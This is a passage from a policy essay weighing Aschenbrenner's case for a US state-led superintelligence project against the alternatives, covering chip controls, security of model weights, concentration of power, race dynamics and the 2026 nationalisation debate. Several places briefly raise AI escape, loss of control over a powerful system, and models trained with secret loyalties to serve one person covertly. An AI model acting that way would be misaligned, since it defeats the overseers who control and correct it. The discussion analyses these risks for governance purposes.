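The newest restrictions could lengthen the lag. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Doubling the interval from six months to a year raises the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. Losing access would then add about three months to Moonshot's average lag,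 even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

This is only a forecast from people with an interest in the outcome, but it suggests that a rival with good methods can still fall behind if it lacks chips. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, estimates that export controls raise Chinese companies' compute costs perhaps threefold, an increase that a year of leaked algorithmic progress could cancel out. His comparison is fair when a company can buy more chips at a higher price, but less so when it can't get them at all, because a method that makes training three times cheaper still needs chips.

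### Would a government do better?

Governments have failed to keep some of their own secrets. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and Aschenbrenner mentions the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945.

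Aschenbrenner accepts that the government's record is imperfect but argues that companies would do worse. Russian hackers have stolen Microsoft executives' emails, and no company can threaten an employee with prison for revealing a national secret. An expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights of human-level AI if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10%. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but the general point is persuasive. Governments also learn from their failures. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began to require two people to approve high-risk actions.

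However, a single government project would put the best methods and models in one place, where one well-placed spy could do more damage than at one of several competing companies. Strict compartmentalization would limit this danger, but it would also slow research more than any other part of level 5.

Secrecy can also let errors survive, as Aschenbrenner's own historical example shows. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water instead. The secrecy succeeded, as Aschenbrenner says, but researchers in separate compartments of an American AI project would also lose some of the protection that comes from seeing one another's work.

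Outside scrutiny would also become harder. Commercial secrecy already limited what METR could publish about Anthropic's research. Under level 5, outside evaluators would probably need security clearances, and the public would have to trust conclusions it couldn't examine. RAND's framework for secrets includes whistleblower protection from level 2 onwards, but someone who reports a danger inside a classified project has far fewer people to tell.

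Aschenbrenner has two good replies. The first is that strong security also protects against terrorists stealing a model and against an AI system trying to escape, so people who worry about safety have their own reasons to want it. The second is that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would give developers time to fix safety problems instead of forcing them to rush. The second reply depends on developers using the extra time for safety.

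Even if all of this is right, the government may not have to run the project. RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach level 5, which is much less than a takeover. The government could vet key staff, warn companies about spies and test their defences, as it does with defence contractors. It could also require the same level of security from every leading developer. That would answer one of Aschenbrenner's best points, that no company wants to accept a slowdown its competitors avoid.

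Defenders of a government project can reply that such arrangements fail when security conflicts with business. A company at level 5 would have to put security ahead of keeping its products running, and might have to keep its best model off the market. Managers who answer to investors will be reluctant, and inspectors may not notice every shortcut. This problem is serious for a company whose most valuable model is also its main product. It is less serious if the model that most needs protection is an automated researcher for internal use, because the company could keep that model in an isolated facility and sell weaker ones.

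Aschenbrenner expects the companies to work as contractors or in a joint venture, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about who decides what to build. Security is a reason for the government to control who has access to weights and secrets, but not by itself a reason for officials to choose which models a company trains.

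## The case for a state-led AI project and the case against

Aschenbrenner wants the government to take charge of frontier AI partly for security. He also thinks only a government can command such a powerful weapon accountably, slow down for safety, pool the country's chips and researchers, and enforce limits abroad.

In *Situational Awareness* he separates these reasons from his prediction that a government project will come, which he calls his main claim. He is much less sure that the project will be competent. It could happen and turn out badly, or it could be a good idea that Congress never funds.

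Anyone who thinks a state-led project is inevitable has a reason to help design a good one early, even if they dislike the idea. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this reasoning but denies that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. The government could also be heavily involved through contracts without merging the companies.

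### Who should command a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner argues that the government should command superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His premises are that superintelligence will be the most powerful military weapon, that democracies put such weapons under elected governments, and that a company's internal rules can't restrain a chief executive who controls one.

He notes that American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished weapon. He also says AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. By contrast, laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries.

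But these restraints depend on people. A president who wanted to seize power would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and many might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, they might obey. Aschenbrenner raises this problem for companies, saying that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them, but it applies to a president too.

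*America's Superintelligence Project* asks for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked. But copying the American rules for nuclear weapons wouldn't achieve this, because the president has sole authority to order a launch, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons adds that members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision.

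To compare the two cases, suppose an AI system can break into almost any computer network and do most of the work of military planners and government officials.

| Who controls it | Possible misuse | What could stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chief executive | Blackmailing officials or seizing power | Police, courts and the army | The system outmatches them, or they find out too late |
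| One president | Spying on opponents or staying in office illegally | Congress, courts, voters and officials who refuse | AI replaces the officials, and nobody else has a comparable system |
| Several rival companies | Any one of them could do what a lone chief executive could | The government, and rivals with similar systems | One company gets far ahead, or the companies collude |

With several companies, more people could try to seize power, but each attempt should be less likely to work. Suppose whoever controls a project has a 5% chance of trying and, without rivals, would succeed 80% of the time. The total risk from a single project is then 4%. With four companies, an attempt is about four times as likely, so the total risk is lower only if rivals cut the success rate to below about 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the case for several companies depends on rivals being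 close enough behind to notice and resist an attempt.

Forethought suggests keeping rival companies close to the leader by requiring the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows 15× a year, those models would be about ten months behind, or less if AI sped up research. But regulators would have to measure effective compute, which outsiders can estimate only roughly, and every sale would create another copy of the weights that spies could steal.

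Forethought's best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though Forethought is very uncertain. A single project would have no competitors with the skill to expose wrongdoing and little commercial reason to share its best systems with the public. It would also be closer to the government than any one company is today. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to covertly serve one person. Such a loyalty would be harder to find with fewer outside experts.

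Aschenbrenner's answer is to build checks into the project. Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, so he would have the Senate confirm key officials. Allied governments that joined the project could provide another check. These are better safeguards than most companies have. Forethought replies that such rules are easier to abandon than competition, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

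Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude is a small example of a check on the government that a state-led project would remove, because nobody outside the government could have refused. But the government punished Anthropic with a label that, according to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. One company's refusal also matters much less when a rival is ready to take its place, as OpenAI was.

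The command argument is therefore very strong against leaving superintelligence to a single chief executive. It is much weaker against leaving it to several companies under public supervision, because a single state-led project would remove some of the outside checks on a president just as those checks became more important.

### Slowing down for safety

Developers may need time to solve safety problems shortly before or after AI starts to improve itself. A company that pauses on its own risks losing its lead to a competitor. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week.

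A national project would still be racing against China. In Aschenbrenner's own example, officials are considering a three-month delay because their safety measurements look ambiguous, when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Merging the American companies wouldn't make that decision easier. Forethought adds that if the government had created the project to beat China, stopping might be politically harder, even with a longer lead.

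The larger the American lead over China, the smaller the share of it a pause would use up. If China is six months behind, a three-month pause uses up half of the lead. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips would bring progress forward by about a year. That could extend the lead to 18 months, and the same pause would then use up only a sixth of it. But this assumes that China wouldn't pool its own chips in response, which seems unlikely if the United States openly announced a race.

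Competition can also encourage safety. Forethought notes that rivals have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. It isn't clear whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to hurry.

A government could also make every company pause without running any of them. It would need the legal power to halt training runs above a certain size, and enough expert staff to judge when to use it. Writing detailed safety standards takes years, as Aschenbrenner says, but ordering a halt can be much quicker, as officials showed in 2026 when they temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5. The safety argument therefore supports emergency powers over training more than a merger.

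### Pooling chips and researchers

The main argument for a state-led project is that it could pool computing power. American companies divide the country's AI chips among competing models, so a single project could train a much larger model than any of them can. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would provide four to five times the compute. A single project could also keep several teams from making the same discoveries separately.

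The gain in compute happens only once, but any loss of innovation would continue every year. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the free-market argument that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so companies find out by competing, whereas officials in charge of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support. Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic.

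By a rough calculation, slower algorithmic progress could cancel the benefit of pooling compute within a few years. A 4.5× gain in compute is 0.65 OOM. If the merger slowed algorithmic progress from 3× a year to 2×, the project would lose 0.18 OOM a year, and the benefit would be gone in under four years. If progress fell from 10× a year, Epoch AI's latest best guess, to 3×, the benefit would last only 15 months. Pooling therefore makes more sense for a short project than a long one, and it would be a serious mistake if AGI turned out to be further away than the planners expected.

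### Limits on other countries

Aschenbrenner also wants the project so that the United States can stop dangerous AI from spreading. He suggests something like the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building bombs. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that joined. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

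Only states can sign and enforce such an agreement, but a state can negotiate limits on an industry without running it. The US government already controls exports of AI chips that private companies design and sell. To promise another country that American companies would stay within a limit, it would need reliable knowledge of what they were training, which inspectors could provide.

A project might even make the agreement harder to reach, because other countries would have to trust a promise of restraint from a government openly seeking a decisive military advantage over them. Inspections would make the promise easier to believe, but the strict secrecy Aschenbrenner recommends would rule out most of them.

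### Would a race provoke an attack?

The most serious objection to a national project is that it could start the conflict it is meant to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as race advocates do, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

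Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this risk: China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, doesn't know about the project, or expects to win. But if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, it wouldn't be racing. The project would be far too large to keep secret. And if China expected to win, an American victory would be far from certain.

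A state that avoided war would still face two other dangers. If it lost control of an AI system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army, that system could defeat the state too. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their fellow citizens.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table uses illustrative numbers to show one state's preferences in a trust dilemma, with 4 as the best outcome.

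| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half, and inspections can raise p. Swapping the payoffs of 4 and 3 gives a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for any value of p.

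They disagree about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worse, because the winner would face all three dangers. Aschenbrenner thinks that the United States could probably manage them and that a Chinese victory would be a disaster. The assumptions about military advantage and rational governments don't settle this, because someone can accept both and still believe that the winner could keep control of its AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

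Inspections would be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but in 2026 companies train their most capable models on the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers. Even a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030 would probably use only a small share of the world's AI chips. Inspectors could find the data centres fairly easily, but they would also have to determine what was running inside them.

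Sabotage is more likely than open war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats sabotage as a deterrent, because a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could disable such a project.

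They also give reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. But they think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan's central role in chipmaking adds to the danger.

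Some plans for a national project would make sabotage more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends combining the project from the start with operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries. Those countries would probably retaliate against the government's own data centres.

The usual reply is that China will race regardless of what the United States does. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence effort. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race. The record up to December 2026 supports them, since China has not merged its AI companies and American companies are spending several times the value of the Chinese plans each year. But China's plans could change quickly, and the announcement of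 an American project is one of the things most likely to change them.

Other critics argue that Aschenbrenner's essays help create the threat they describe. Whether a danger is treated as a national security matter depends partly on how influential people talk about it. Once officials see AI as a contest for national survival, they are more willing to accept emergency measures and less willing to consider a joint pause. The critics compare this with the 1940s, when proposals for international control of atomic energy failed and an arms race followed.

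This criticism is plausible but hard to test. The official commission called for a Manhattan-style programme soon after the essays appeared, but rivalry with China was already shaping American policy. Aschenbrenner could answer that staying silent about a real danger wouldn't remove it. The criticism does show that his prediction can affect what happens, because the officials it describes can read it and act on it.

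### How AI differs from the bomb

Much of the case for a state-led project relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company, but she argues that it is leading to misguided policy. A company releases an AI model to the public, and the harm comes later, when some users carry out cyberattacks or try to make biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of this public release, and they do their damage when a leader orders their use.

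| | The atomic bomb | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state paid for it and owned it from the start | Companies own the models and pay for most of the work |
| Verification | Inspectors can look for rare materials and special plants, and count missiles | Chips are countable, but they have many uses, and software is easy to copy |
| Civilian use | Power stations came after the bomb and are separate from it | The same model can do office work and help a hacker |

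The difference in ownership means a government would have to take over an existing business. No investor lost a business when the army started building atomic bombs in 1942. OpenAI alone was worth $852 billion in March 2026, about seven times what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today. A contract or joint venture would be cheaper than buying the company, but its owners would have to agree.

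Verification is also harder because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both believe they were ahead, or both fear they were behind.

Aschenbrenner replies to the concern about civilian use by arguing that military projects have often led to flourishing private industries. Boeing built long-range bombers for the air force before using the technology in the 707 airliner, and he expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period is over. But AI companies already sell models close to their best, whereas the 707 wasn't yet in service when Boeing designed the bombers. Putting military needs first would therefore mean withholding new models from paying customers, possibly for years.

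### The nationalisation debate of 2026

By 2026 public ownership of AI had supporters and opponents on both the left and the right. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*, report that Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI, held in a fund that would spread the profits among the public. Altman asked for a meeting and told Sanders that he supported the general idea but that 50% was too much. Trump talked about a "partnership" with the American people.

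Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) cites July reports that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt sees the offer less as a dividend for the public than as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes from the left and argue that critics overlook the civic benefits.

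David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). R Street Institute opposes both outright government ownership and equity stakes, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. On this question, Sacks's and R Street's positions were closer to each other than to the president's.

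Most of these proposals concern money rather than control. A 5% shareholder can't choose which models a company trains, so OpenAI's offer wouldn't have brought Aschenbrenner's project noticeably closer. A 50% stake could, but only if the shares carried votes and officials used them to direct research.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026), a journalist who writes about the security state, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to take the AI companies without paying for them. He would use the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth reportedly threatened to use against Anthropic. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so an uncompensated seizure would probably fail in court.

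Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to a weapon too dangerous for private owners, but Ackerman is alarmed that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, while Aschenbrenner wants that state to run the project. Ackerman's plan to seize the companies in the public's name also has the weakness of the single president in the thought experiment, because the next president would inherit the companies no matter who had seized them.

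The companies themselves have encouraged such proposals. R Street Institute links the latest calls for nationalisation to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, said AI companies were inviting nationalisation by threatening white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Altman has said it might be better if AGI were a government project. When a company describes its product as a possible weapon of mass destruction, politicians can be expected to ask why it is in private hands. But the warnings could be correct, and if companies kept quiet to avoid nationalisation, everyone would be less prepared.

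### Alternatives to a single national project

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to train | Who can order a pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Companies | Officials, within their legal powers | Rules may lag behind the technology |
| Contracting | The state for the models it orders, companies for the rest | The state, for the work it pays for | The most capable model may be outside the contract |
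| Several supervised companies | Companies, with approval for each large advance | One supervisor, for all of them at once | The supervisor needs rare skills and can make mistakes |
| International project | The member governments | The members together | It is slow to set up, and outsiders may still race |

Regulation is the option that changes the least. Khanna (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?* that the state should set and enforce the rules for AI rather than lead its development, and should set up controlled environments for testing new tools. This approach suits harms that develop over years. It is less convincing if AI starts to improve itself within months, although emergency powers to stop a training run would help.

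Contracting works well for military systems because the armed forces can specify what they need and pay for it. It gives the government much less control over a dangerous model that a company develops with its own money. The government could demand control over that model as a condition of its contracts, but the company could refuse the work, as Anthropic did.

An international project would reduce the danger of a race, at least among its members. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this option. One of its models is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. A similar AGI project would treat AI as shared commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The United States could lead it, and partner countries would have votes and a share of the benefits.

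Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies would give allies some say, but China would see it much as it would see an American project. Including China would reduce its fear of the project, but would require far more trust than the United States and China have in each other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, so the stakes of membership could be higher than for any earlier international body.

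Forethought also describes arrangements that fall between a single project and ordinary competition. A central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before making a much more capable one. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

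Keeping several companies under a supervisor that can approve or stop large training runs seems the best of these options for now. Officials could order all the companies to pause, and rivals would still be able to expose one another's abuses. It would also look less like a bid for military dominance than a national project would. The main drawback is that chips would remain divided among the companies. But this arrangement works only while several companies are close to the frontier. If one of them automated its research and left the others far behind, its rivals could no longer check it, and the case for the government taking control of it would become much stronger.
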